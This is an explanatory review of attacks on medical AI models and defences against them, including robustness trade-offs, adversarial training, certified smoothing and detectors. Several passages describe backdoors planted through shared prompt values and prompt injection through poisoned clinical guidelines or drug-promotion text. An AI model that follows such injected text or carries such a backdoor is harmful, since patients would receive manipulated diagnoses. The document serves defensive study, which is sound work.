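# Defending medical AI models against manipulation without losing clinical accuracy

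## What does it mean to manipulate a medical AI model, and what must a defence achieve?

Medical AI models are computer programs that learn from past cases how to handle new ones. Some classify images, for example by scoring a chest X-ray for pneumonia. Others work with language, for example to draft a summary or answer a question from a patient's record. Manipulating such a model means deliberately changing the data it learned from, the model itself, or the scan or text it is processing, so that it gives a wrong answer that suits whoever made the change.

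A defence is any measure that makes such manipulation harder or less harmful. It is hard to stop an attacker while keeping the model as accurate as before on cases that nobody has tampered with. A hospital could easily block attacks by switching the model off or rejecting every unusual scan, but this would also deny ordinary patients the model's help.

### Image classifiers and language models

An image classifier is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Developers train it on images that doctors have labelled, such as skin photographs marked benign or malignant. A training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the model's answers are from the doctors' labels. After training, the model computes a score for each possible label on a new image and returns the label with the highest score, or flags a disease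 when its score passes a threshold. *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems* gives CheXNet, which detects pneumonia in chest X-rays, as a prominent example. Other classifiers work on CT scans, eye photographs and tissue slides.

Some newer classifiers also use text. *BAPLe++* (Khan, Nawaz and colleagues, 2026) studies medical foundation models, which are trained on large collections of captioned medical images and then adapted to particular tasks. One part of the model turns the image into a list of numbers, another does the same for a short phrase naming each possible diagnosis, and the model picks the phrase whose list is closest to the image's. A hospital with few labelled scans can adapt such a model by prompt learning, which leaves the weights unchanged and learns only a small set of extra values that go in front of each diagnosis name. Institutions can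 easily share these values, which is convenient but also a weakness.

During training, an algorithm adjusts a language model's weights so that the model gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in a text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the answers they want. In use, the model receives the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's question and often some documents, such as clinic notes or a guideline that a search tool has fetched. It builds its answer from all of this material, one fragment at a time. The instructions and the clinic notes reach the model as one run of text, which does not guarantee that it will follow the instructions and treat the notes only as information.

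### Where an attacker can act

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) sorts attacks by whether they happen during a model's training or after its deployment.

In data poisoning, an attacker who controls part of the training data corrupts it by adding or changing samples. Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026), in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, describe a hypothetical insider who adds about 250 doctored images to a training set of a million, so that a hospital network's model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients. They chose that number because they conclude from 41 earlier security studies that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can be enough to compromise a model, and that the absolute number matters more than the share. If that holds for clinical models, collecting more data protects less than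 one would expect, since 250 images are only 0.025% of the set. The 100 to 500 range comes from pooled research on several kinds of model and was not measured on a working hospital system.

Poisoning may make a model worse in general, or it may plant a backdoor, a hidden fault that makes the model give the attacker's chosen label when a trigger appears in the image. The trigger can be a small visible patch or a pattern too faint to see. The model still labels clean images correctly, so checking it on clean scans, as hospitals do, will not reveal the fault.

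An attacker can also plant a backdoor by tampering with a model's weights or with a component added to the model. Khan and colleagues describe two ways this could happen in medicine. A dishonest service provider could take a hospital's clean, labelled X-rays and return a set of learned prompt values that contain a backdoor, or an attacker could post such values in a public repository for hospitals to download. Khan and colleagues build on an earlier attack of this type, which succeeded more than 90% of the time across several models and datasets while maintaining accuracy on clean images. Fine-tuning exposes language models to similar attacks, which *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* examines alongside attacks that alter prompts.

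With a finished model in use, the attacker can turn to the images it receives. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, often invisibly to people, so that the model gets it wrong. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, define it formally. Take an image x with true label y and add a change δ. The result is an adversarial example if

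f(x + δ) ≠ y, while the distance between x and x + δ is at most ε.

The limit ε (epsilon) is called the perturbation budget. In the version that Dong and colleagues mainly use, it caps the change to each pixel. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* reports that changes of ε = 0.004 can cut accuracy to 25.6% on CT, 23.9% on mammography and 6.4% on MRI. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.004 is about one step on the 256-step grey scale of an ordinary digital image. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 6.4% means that the changes steer the model towards the wrong answer as well as degrading the image.

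The last route of attack is prompt injection, in which someone places text in the material a language model reads in order to change its output. NIST defines it as an attack that exploits how untrusted input is joined to instructions from a more trusted party. In a direct injection, the text is in the user's own question. *Ensuring Safety and Trust* put malicious text, such as a promotion for a particular drug, before medical exam questions and tested whether models still chose the correct answer. In an indirect injection, the text is in a document that the model consults later. *MPIB* (2026), a test set for medical prompt injection, includes a poisoned guideline update that looks like an authoritative source. In that case, the clinician asking the question has done nothing unusual and may never see the planted text.

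### Who attacks, with what knowledge and reach

No defence works against every attacker, so a claim about a defence needs a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can change.

NIST divides attackers' goals into integrity (making the model give wrong outputs), availability (making it slow or useless) and privacy (extracting data from it). Misdiagnosis is an integrity failure. A targeted attack aims for one particular wrong answer, such as "no tumour", while an untargeted attack aims for any error. The difference matters for testing because a fraudster needs a specific result on a specific scan, while a saboteur does not.

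*SoK* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of security research on healthcare AI, describes who might have a motive to manipulate a model. A patient might want a false negative to escape the stigma of a diagnosis, or a false positive to move up a surgical waiting list. A clinician might want findings that justify extra billing. Insurers may have the most money at stake, but they usually have little access and would need a partner. As evidence of motive, the survey cites a US case in which prosecutors charged 193 people, 76 of them doctors, nurse practitioners and other medical professionals, over healthcare fraud that caused $1.6 billion in losses. The case is evidence that people in medicine commit fraud for money on a large scale, but not that any of them has attacked a model.

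Attackers also differ in what they know. Those with full ("white-box") knowledge have the model's design, weights and training data. Those with partial ("grey-box") knowledge might know the design but not the weights, or have data similar to the hospital's. Those with query-only ("black-box") access can submit inputs and see the answers. Few patients or clinicians would have full knowledge, but NIST explains that testing with it shows how a system holds up in the worst case. Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because an attacker can often build an adversarial example on a stand-in model and then use it on the real one, an effect called transferability. According to *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2019 that partial knowledge was enough for effective attacks in several areas of medicine, with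 changes that a clinician would not notice.

An attacker's reach is what they can change, and it varies widely between published threat models. In Abtahi and colleagues' model, the attacker is a radiology technician or records clerk who can add samples during normal work but cannot touch the model's code or the computers that train it. In *MPIB*'s indirect attack, the attacker writes the retrieved document but controls neither the question nor the system prompt. An adversarial example requires access only to the patient's scan. A backdoor normally requires access twice, first to plant the fault and later to put the trigger into a scan, so a defence can stop the attack by removing either kind of access.

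Researchers have studied these possibilities unevenly. Of the studies that Chang and colleagues surveyed, 43.8% dealt with adversarial examples and 41.1% with diagnosis from images, but only 2% with predicting a patient's risk of disease. Evidence about defences is therefore most plentiful for altered images, and success there is little evidence that a defence will work against a poisoned training set or a doctored record. The list of threats is still growing. In November 2026 NIST released a draft of a new taxonomy in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), which again classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. According to NIST's announcement (2026), the draft concentrates on agentic systems, which take actions as well as producing answers. NIST is accepting comments until December 18.

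### Attacks, ordinary errors and distribution shift

Medical models also make mistakes when nobody is attacking them. A classifier may miss a faint fracture, or a language model may misread an abbreviation. A common cause is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. For example, *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound* explains that how an ultrasound image looks depends heavily on the probe's frequency and each manufacturer's processing, so a model trained on one hospital's images may do worse on another's machines.

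NIST excludes inaccuracy caused by design flaws from its taxonomy of attacks. The two differ in intent and also mathematically. A new scanner changes images in ways unrelated to the model's weak points, whereas an attacker searches for those weak points. In Dong and colleagues' formulation, the attacker seeks the change δ, within the budget ε, that makes the model's loss as large as possible. Tests on noisy or unfamiliar scans measure average performance under accidental changes, so they cannot replace a test of the worst case.

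A hospital may still find it hard to tell an attack from an ordinary problem. Abtahi and colleagues point out that if a poisoned model misses cancers mainly in one demographic group, the errors look like the inequalities that doctors already know about, or like an ordinary shift in the data. They estimate that detection would commonly take six to twelve months, but they projected this from scenarios because they had no documented incidents to time. Their argument still seems sound, because accuracy can fall without an attack and can stay steady in a model that has a backdoor.

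### The measures, with a worked example

Suppose a model screens 1,000 chest X-rays, 100 of them from patients with pneumonia (the numbers are invented). An attacker then alters each image, by no more than a fixed amount, to push the model towards the wrong answer.

| Images | True state | Model answers "pneumonia" | Model answers "no pneumonia" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | Pneumonia (100) | 80 | 20 |
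| Untouched | No pneumonia (900) | 45 | 855 |
| Altered | Pneumonia (100) | 30 | 70 |
| Altered | No pneumonia (900) | 360 | 540 |

Clean accuracy is the share of untouched images the model classifies correctly, which is 80 + 855 out of 1,000, or 93.5%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model clears, 855 out of 900, or 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom the model wrongly flags, 45 out of 900, or 5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, or 87.5%. It is useful because plain accuracy can make a poor model look good when disease is uncommon. A model that labelled every image "no pneumonia" would have 90% accuracy here but 50% balanced accuracy.

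Robust accuracy is the share of altered images the model gets right, here 30 + 540 out of 1,000, or 57%. This figure can be interpreted only alongside the budget and the attack used to measure it. It is an upper limit on the model's worst-case accuracy within that budget, because a stronger attack could lower it.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the model gives the wrong output the attacker wanted. If an attacker wants to hide pneumonia and the model misses 70 of 100 patients who have it, the rate is 70%. But those 70 include 20 patients the model had also missed without the attack. Some researchers count only the cases the model first got right, which makes the rate 50 out of 80, or 62.5%. Two papers can therefore report different rates for the same result.

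For language models, researchers must also decide what counts as a wrong output, because a model might obey a planted instruction in a trivial way that harms no one. *MPIB* therefore assesses whether the answer is clinically unsafe, not only whether the model complied or refused.

False positives matter especially when the defence is a detector that flags suspected tampering. Suppose ten of 10,000 scans have been altered, and a detector catches nine of them with a false-positive rate of 5%. It will also flag about 500 genuine scans, so fewer than one alarm in fifty is real. A detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate on the same scans. Rajput, Zuberi and colleagues make the same point in *Mapping Machine Learning–Driven Cybersecurity Solutions in Health Care* about attacks on hospital networks, where nearly all traffic is harmless. They warn that staff who face too many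 false alarms may overlook the real ones.

These measures are standard, but most of the well-known tests that use them are not medical. *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models* lists five robustness benchmarks and competitions, and their datasets consist of everyday photographs, handwritten digits and spoken commands, with no medical scans.

### Three demands on a defence

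To be worth using in a hospital, a defence must lower the attack success rate and maintain clinical performance on unmanipulated cases, even when the attacker knows the defence is there.

Each of these goals is easy to meet alone. A model that answers "pneumonia" to every X-ray cannot be manipulated into missing pneumonia, but it is useless for diagnosis. Leaving the model unchanged preserves its clinical performance but also leaves it open to manipulation. Khan and colleagues require the defended model to stay accurate on clean images and the trigger to have no control over its output. They also assume, realistically for a hospital, that the defender has only a small set of clean labelled images and cannot retrain the underlying model.

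Clinical performance has to mean sensitivity and specificity as well as overall accuracy. If a defence lowers the sensitivity of the model in the table from 80% to 74% and specificity stays the same, clean accuracy falls only from 93.5% to 92.9%, but the model misses six more pneumonia patients in every thousand people it screens.

How much clean accuracy is it reasonable to give up? Ordinary patients pay the cost of a defence every day, and it brings a benefit only when somebody attacks. Say that a defence costs L points of clean accuracy and adds G points of robust accuracy, and that a share p of all cases are attacks. The model then gives more correct answers overall only if

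p > L / (L + G).

With a loss of 3 points and a gain of 18, attacks would have to make up more than one case in seven for the gain to outweigh the loss. If one case in a thousand were an attack, the same gain would justify a loss of less than 0.02 points. This calculation undervalues defences in some respects. It treats all errors as equally bad, although an attacker will choose the cases where an error does the most damage, and it ignores the people whom a good defence discourages from trying. Still, it explains why a modest loss of accuracy that a computer scientist might readily accept can be a serious objection in a clinic. NIST regards some trade-off between robustness and accuracy as inherent, but experiments are needed to determine its size for medical images.

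A defence must hold up against attackers who know how it works, because its details can leak. Vendors describe their products, staff change jobs, and an attacker who can query the model can learn a good deal by trial and error. A filter that removes one kind of noise may work very well until someone designs a change that passes through it. Many published defences have failed when researchers tested them with attacks designed to get past them.

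### What "adaptive" and "AI-aware" mean

Researchers use the word "adaptive" for both attacks and defences, but with different meanings. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. NIST counts it as a form of full-knowledge testing in which the evaluator explicitly tracks what the attacker knows about the protections. An adaptive defence is one that changes its response to fit the input, or that its operators update as new attacks appear. A filter that smooths suspicious scans more heavily than others and a detector that engineers retrain every month are both adaptive in this sense. This does not mean that either can withstand an adaptive attack, and a completely fixed defence might do better.

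The term "AI-aware" also needs defining. When NIST released a draft guide for organisations in December 2025, it used "AI-aware cybersecurity" to describe the overlap of three activities: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that criminals carry out with AI. A narrower sense is more useful for clinical models, in which an AI-aware defence addresses the ways AI models fail, as distinct from protecting networks and accounts in general. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence* quotes a similar distinction from the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, which says attackers may target training data and trained models, or the underlying computer systems.

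Defending an AI model is therefore a different task from using AI to defend a hospital, though the two are often grouped together. Rajput and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of machine learning for cybersecurity in health care. The most common application was detecting network intruders, and only one study showed a system in real-world use. An intrusion detector might catch a criminal who breaks into the image archive, but nothing would trigger it when an authorised staff member uploads an X-ray in which every pixel has shifted by one shade of grey.

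## Does making an image model robust cost diagnostic accuracy?

Making an image model robust usually lowers its diagnostic accuracy. In medical studies published since mid-2025, the loss on untouched images ranges from undetectable to about 12 percentage points, depending on the task, the training method and how strong an attack the model must withstand. Most of this evidence concerns adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway.

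### Adversarial training

Where ordinary training reduces the loss on the training images as they are, adversarial training reduces it on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write this as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

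Here θ stands for the weights and L for the loss, and the other symbols are as before. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the most damaging change, and the outer minimum represents the developer's choice of weights to limit that damage. For each batch of images, the algorithm searches for damaging changes with the weights fixed, then adjusts the weights using the altered images, which stay fixed during this step.

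Finding the exact worst change is impractical for a large network, so developers approximate it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD calculates which way to change each pixel to raise the loss, changes it slightly, trims any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images* (Mouton, Rabe and colleagues, 2026) used ten such steps, which made training take about ten times as much computation. The finished model runs at its normal speed. However, it has learned only from the changes PGD found, so its robustness has to be measured and is not guaranteed.

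### The TRADES loss

Adversarial training in this form uses only altered images. A popular variant called TRADES, which *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) introduced, uses the untouched images as well. It starts from a simple sum:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of untouched images that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that a permitted change can push across the line between two diagnoses. In the invented pneumonia example above, the model was wrong on 6.5% of untouched images and 43% of altered ones. If the attack corrected none of the original mistakes, the boundary error was 36.5%.

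TRADES has one term for each kind of error. In the form that Mouton and colleagues used, the loss for an image is

CE(y, f(x)) + β × KL(f(x) ‖ f(x + δ))

The first term, cross-entropy, is small when the model gives a high probability to the doctor's label on the untouched image. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the model's probabilities change when the attacker alters the image, and is zero if they do not change. Only the first term trains the model to diagnose, because the second does not include the label y and is zero even if the model gives the same wrong probabilities for both images.

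The weight β sets how much diagnostic accuracy the developer will give up for stability. Suppose model A gives the true diagnosis a probability of 90% on an untouched scan and 60% on the altered version, while model B gives it 75% and 70%. The two loss terms are 0.11 and 0.23 for A, and 0.29 and 0.01 for B. With β at zero, TRADES is ordinary training and A has the lower loss. With β at 5, the value that Mouton and colleagues chose, A's total is 1.24 and B's is 0.32. Above a β of about 0.8, training favours B, which is less confident on untouched scans and will misdiagnose some patients as a result.

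### Is the loss unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) makes the best-known argument that making a model robust lowers its accuracy. In an example with invented numbers, one obvious sign on a scan indicates the right diagnosis in 90% of patients. The scan also contains 900 faint, independent patterns, each of which leans towards the right diagnosis by only a tenth of its normal variation between patients. A model that averages the faint patterns is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker who can shift each pattern by twice its lean can make all 900 lean towards the wrong diagnosis, and the same model is then right about 0.1% of the time. Shifts that small cannot reverse the obvious sign, so a model that relies on it alone is right 90% of the time with or without an attack. More training images would not remove this conflict, because it is a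 property of the scans.

Real networks may lose accuracy for other reasons, which developers could fix. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes a reply by Nakkiran, who argued that robustly trained models lose accuracy because they are not complex enough to be both accurate and robust. If so, a larger network should do better.

Another possible cause is a shortage of data. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) combines TRADES with self-training, in which an ordinary model labels a large pool of unlabelled images. The robust model then trains on these images as well as the original labelled ones. On the extra images, one part of the loss keeps the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's, and another keeps them stable under attack. This could suit medicine, where scans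 are plentiful and expert labels are expensive, though gathering scans from many places would also give attackers more opportunities to poison the data.

Theory cannot settle which explanation fits medical images. That depends on how much diagnostic models rely on patterns that a tiny change can reverse.

### How much medical models rely on fragile patterns

Mouton and colleagues tested this on five tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small, standardised medical images. The tasks were to recognise tissue types on bowel pathology slides (PathMNIST), eye disease on retinal scans (OctMNIST), pneumonia on chest X-rays, organs on CT slices and tumours on breast ultrasound. They call a feature robust if it still indicates the right class after a small adversarial change, and nonrobust if the change makes it indicate another class.

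To isolate the nonrobust features, they first trained an ordinary classifier. For each training image it classified correctly, they picked a target label at random and altered the image by at most 4/255 per pixel until the classifier gave that label. They then assigned the target label to the altered image and trained a new classifier on these images alone. To a radiologist, this training set would look like the original scans with the wrong labels. Because the visible anatomy was no longer correlated with the labels, the new classifier could learn only from the faint patterns that the alteration had changed.

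When tested on unaltered images with their correct labels, the new classifier had a balanced accuracy of 59.24% on PathMNIST, where guessing among nine tissue types would give 11%. It reached 81.62% on the pneumonia task, where guessing would give 50%. The fragile patterns therefore contain diagnostic information, and a model that ignores them has less information to use for diagnosis.

For the opposite test, Mouton and colleagues used TRADES to train models that rely mainly on robust features. They attacked all the models with AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks run together, and also tested them on MedMNIST-C, which contains the same test images with artificial blur, noise, contrast changes and similar damage. They report these balanced accuracies for two of the tasks:

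| Test images | PathMNIST, ordinary | PathMNIST, robust | OctMNIST, ordinary | OctMNIST, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 88.55% | 76.08% | 82.90% | 72.60% |
| AutoAttack, budget 4/255 | about 0% | 57.45% | about 0% | 59.00% |
| Artificial damage (average) | 24.89% | 45.78% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

Across the five tasks, robust training lowered accuracy on untouched images by 2 to 12 points, and the robust models scored between 57% and 74% under attack. They also did better on damaged images in every task except pneumonia. Doubling the size of the perturbations used in training to 8/255 lowered accuracy on untouched images slightly further.

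The experiment was careful, but its conditions differed from those in a clinic. The images were 32 pixels wide, too coarse to show many of the details a radiologist looks for, and every model had the same network design. The damage was artificial, so the results do not show how well the models would work on images from another hospital's scanner. The ordinary models were also not trained on damaged images. Such training might have closed part of the gap using fewer resources.

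### When would the robust model be the better choice?

On PathMNIST the robust model gives up 12.47 points on untouched images and gains 57.45 on attacked ones. By the break-even formula above, it gives more right answers overall only if the share of attacked images exceeds

12.47 / (12.47 + 57.45) ≈ 0.178

or about 18%. For OctMNIST the figure is about 15%. (Since these are balanced accuracies, the sums assume that every class is equally common.) It is hard to imagine a pathology department in which one slide in six is an attack. Judged on average accuracy alone, the hospital should keep the fragile model.

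However, average accuracy is a poor guide because attackers choose their targets. Someone who alters one scan in a thousand can lower a model's overall accuracy by at most 0.1 points, too little for anyone to notice, yet every one of those patients may get the wrong diagnosis. Errors also differ in harm. Mistaking muscle for connective tissue on a slide may change nothing, a false alarm may lead to an unnecessary biopsy, and a missed cancer may be fatal. If an error caused by an attacker does w times as much harm on average as an ordinary one, the break-even share of attacked images becomes L / (L + wG), where L is the accuracy lost on clean images and G is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. With w at 20, the PathMNIST figure drops from 18% to about 1.1%. The right value of w is uncertain, partly because some of the robust model's extra mistakes on ordinary patients will also be missed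 cancers.

The robust PathMNIST model also does better on degraded images, scoring 46% against the standard model's 25%. Even with no attacks, it would score higher overall once about 37% of images were as badly degraded as those in MedMNIST-C. If 30% were, it would score higher overall once attacks made up about 3.5% of images. However, a model that scores 46% on degraded slides is not fit for use on them.

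*Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) measures how often ordinary image damage causes errors. It defines probabilistic robustness as the chance that a model still gives the correct label after a random change, drawn from a stated distribution within a set limit. If one change in a million causes an error on an image, the model scores almost perfectly on that image by this measure but fails a worst-case test. Zhang and colleagues consider the probabilistic measure more relevant to clinical practice. On PathMNIST, a common network called ResNet-18 had a clean accuracy of 90.68% but a probabilistic robustness of 66.03% for defocus and 40.20% for motion blur. The larger ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images but scored only 40.74% for motion blur. These results are good reason to worry about blurred slides, but they do not show how well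 either model would resist an attack.

### Studies that report smaller losses

Several studies suggest that the drop in accuracy can be much smaller than 12 points. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues combined adversarial training with data augmentation, the use of artificially varied copies of each image. Their loss function rewards accuracy on the attacked image and penalises disagreement between the model's outputs for the untouched, augmented and attacked versions. They tested the method on 6,432 chest X-rays, 9,173 mammograms and 3,119 frames from lung ultrasound videos. Accuracy on untouched images did not fall for X-rays or mammograms. It fell somewhat for ultrasound, where accuracy under attack stayed above 70% at the largest attack budget they tried.

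These results may overstate robustness because the only attack was PGD with 20 steps. The mammogram figures look odd, since models trained against a budget of 0.15 withstood much larger ones, and even the undefended model stayed above 50% until the budget reached 5. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues suspect that attacks are harder to craft on high-resolution images. Alternatively, 20 steps may have been too few to find the worst change to a million pixels, in which case the true robust accuracy is lower than measured.

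Gerhart and Iyangar (2025), in *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, report an even better trade-off on skin images from the ISIC 2020 collection. Adversarial training alone cut the success of attacks by 58% but lowered clean accuracy by 12%. A hybrid defence, which added JPEG compression, a smoothing filter and a step that removes noise from the network's internal features, blocked 72% of adversarial inputs and lowered clean accuracy by only 3%. The paper gives no perturbation budget or number of attack steps, so the 72% could reflect a strong defence or a weak attack. No test used an attack designed to get past the filters. The paper also says the hybrid preserved 89% of the original clean accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with a 3% drop unless 89% is the final accuracy, down from 92%. Nor does it explain why extra filtering, which normally discards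 detail, should recover most of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

*SafeMed-R1* (Pramana, Ray and colleagues, 2025) uses more data, almost 89,000 image-question pairs covering eight types of imaging. It tests a vision-language model, which answers written questions about an image. Adversarial fine-tuning lowered the model's clean accuracy from 95.43% to 92.77% and raised its accuracy under a PGD attack from 26.07% to 82.27%. The break-even share is therefore about 4.5%, a quarter of the PathMNIST figure.

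Pramana and colleagues' results also fit the idea that fragile patterns are useful. Before any medical fine-tuning, the same model scored 78% on clean images and 59.5% under attack. Ordinary fine-tuning made it much more accurate but also much easier to fool, as one would expect if it had learned to use fragile patterns. However, they attacked only the images, used only PGD, and did not target the model's reasoning.

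In at least one application, researchers found no loss of accuracy from adversarial training. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) studied a network that judges CT image quality in place of human readers, to help engineers choose scanner settings. The training made no statistically significant difference to how well the network detected and located the target, and it still matched human observers. This task is narrower than diagnosis and perhaps depends less on faint patterns.

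### Randomised smoothing

A better attack may yet defeat any of these methods. Randomised smoothing instead provides a mathematical guarantee. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the standard version in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of a scan, adds different random noise of strength σ to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common label. A small change to the scan only slightly shifts the distribution of noisy copies, so if the classifier gives almost all of them the same label, the change cannot overturn the majority.

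Let p_A be a lower limit on the probability of the winning label and p_B an upper limit on that of the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the attacker's alteration is smaller than

R = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ at 0.5, p_A at 90% and p_B at 10%, the certified radius R is about 0.64. More noise or a more decisive vote makes it larger. The proof assumes nothing about the classifier or about what the attacker knows, so it holds even against someone with full knowledge of the defence.

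The guarantee is narrower than it may sound because R measures the Euclidean size of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every pixel value. Cohen and colleagues explain that a radius of 1 covers a change of 8 grey levels to each of 1,000 pixels. On a colour image 224 pixels square, shifting every value by one grey level produces a change of about 1.5. Most reported certified radii are smaller than that, so they do not cover an attacker who alters the whole image by 4/255, as in Mouton and colleagues' tests.

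The guarantee also covers only the stability of the label, so it can hold even when the label is wrong. The guarantee can fail with a small probability that the operator chooses, such as one in a thousand, because the system estimates the vote from a sample. When the vote is close, the system abstains, which an attacker can exploit to deny patients an answer. *Position* (2025) argues more generally that certified robustness does not yet mean a model is secure.

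Smoothing lowers accuracy because noise hides detail. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, Cohen and colleagues' best setting for a radius of 0.5 reached 67% accuracy on clean images and 49% certified accuracy, the share of images labelled correctly with a guarantee at that radius. Their best setting for a radius of 3 reached 44% accuracy on clean images and 12% certified accuracy. Certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies took 110 seconds. Predicting a label without a certificate, using 100 copies, took 0.15 seconds, but the system abstained on 12% of images.

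In medicine, Dhar, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity*, compared plain smoothing with their own method, HyCAS, which adds randomness inside the network and limits how quickly its scores can change. Their certified accuracies on a public collection of chest X-rays were:

| Method | Noise σ | No attack | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
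|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain smoothing | 0.25 | 77.4% | 43.5% | 15.7% |
| Plain smoothing | 1.0 | 66.4% | 42.9% | 22.8% |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 81.6% | 61.9% | 38.6% |
| HyCAS | 1.0 | 71.7% | 60.6% | 41.4% |

HyCAS is better in every column, but the higher noise setting lowers its accuracy on untouched X-rays by ten points and raises it at the larger radius by three. Dhar and colleagues also ran AutoAttack on the same collection at a budget of 8/255. HyCAS scored 86.9% and ordinary adversarial training 74.2%, with almost equal clean accuracy. These figures can't be combined with those in the table, because HyCAS's clean accuracy was 89.5% in the AutoAttack comparison and at most 81.6% in the table.

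Certified accuracy can also make a poor model look better than it is. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) used prompt learning to adapt medical vision-language models to noise. This worked well on bowel pathology images, with 82.0% clean accuracy and 81.0% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25. Certifying an image took 1.9 seconds, after 40 seconds of training. On a two-class COVID X-ray task at a radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 52.8% and clean accuracy was 53.0%. On a three-class pneumonia task, certified accuracy was 33.4% and clean accuracy was 34.6%. The results on these last two tasks are close to what guessing would achieve if the classes were equally common. A model that gives nearly every patient the same label is very stable, which would explain the small gap between clean and certified accuracy.

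Clinicians often use a model's confidence as well as its label, but smoothing does not certify the confidence. *CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) tries to bound how far confidence can drift from actual accuracy under changes of radius 0.1. Across the eight MedMNIST tasks without a known shift between training and test images, the bound held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges tested. The bound relies on an approximation, so it is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee. It was also loose, typically 0.3 to 0.5 away from the true error on a scale from 0 to 1.

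### Does the loss fall evenly?

The effect on accuracy varies by type of imaging. Pramana and colleagues report an average loss of 2.66 points with their method. Accuracy fell by 4.8 points on retinal OCT scans, nearly twice the average, and by about 3 on MRI, skin and microscope images, but it rose by 0.6 on X-rays and 1.6 on eye photographs.

Within a single task, the loss of accuracy may fall mainly on difficult cases. Pramana and colleagues attribute the loss to smoother boundaries between diagnoses, which cause the model to misclassify some clean images near them. Images of early or faint disease are likely to lie there, while those of an advanced tumour probably do not. If so, robust training would do the most harm to the patients for whom early detection matters most. A study could test this inference by reporting sensitivity for each stage of disease, but none of the trials of adversarial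 training described here did.

These studies also don't measure the effect on different groups of patients. Gerhart and Iyangar considered age, sex and skin tone when they prepared their data, but they report one figure per defence for all patients. An average loss of 3 points could mean 3 points for each group, or 1 point for nine patients in ten and 21 points for the rest. A group with few training images may have fewer robust features for the model to learn, so the second pattern is plausible. Many datasets already have the labels needed to check, including the one Gerhart and Iyangar used, which lists each patient's age and sex.

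## Can tampered images be detected without changing the model?

Detectors can catch many tampered images without changing the diagnostic model. This matters in medicine because a hospital validates a model with one particular set of weights. Adversarial training changes those weights, so the hospital has to validate the model again, and the model may lose some accuracy. A detector runs alongside the model and doesn't change its answers on unflagged scans. The drawbacks are that detectors raise false alarms on genuine scans, each check takes time, and some patients have to do without the model's answer.

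### Looking for unusual activity inside the model

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's output into a new list of numbers, called features. An attacker changes the image to alter the final diagnosis, but those changes often produce unusual features in the intermediate layers.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built a detector on this idea that works with a finished model. The developer runs the training images through the model and records the features at a chosen layer. For each diagnosis c, the developer calculates the average features, μ_c. The developer also calculates a covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much each feature normally varies and which features vary together. For a new image x with features f(x), the detector measures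 the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest diagnosis:

D(x) = min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

The detector raises an alarm if D is above a threshold. The Σ⁻¹ in the middle makes the distance depend on how much each feature normally varies. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, an image 5 units from the average on both gets 25 from the first feature and only 0.25 from the second.

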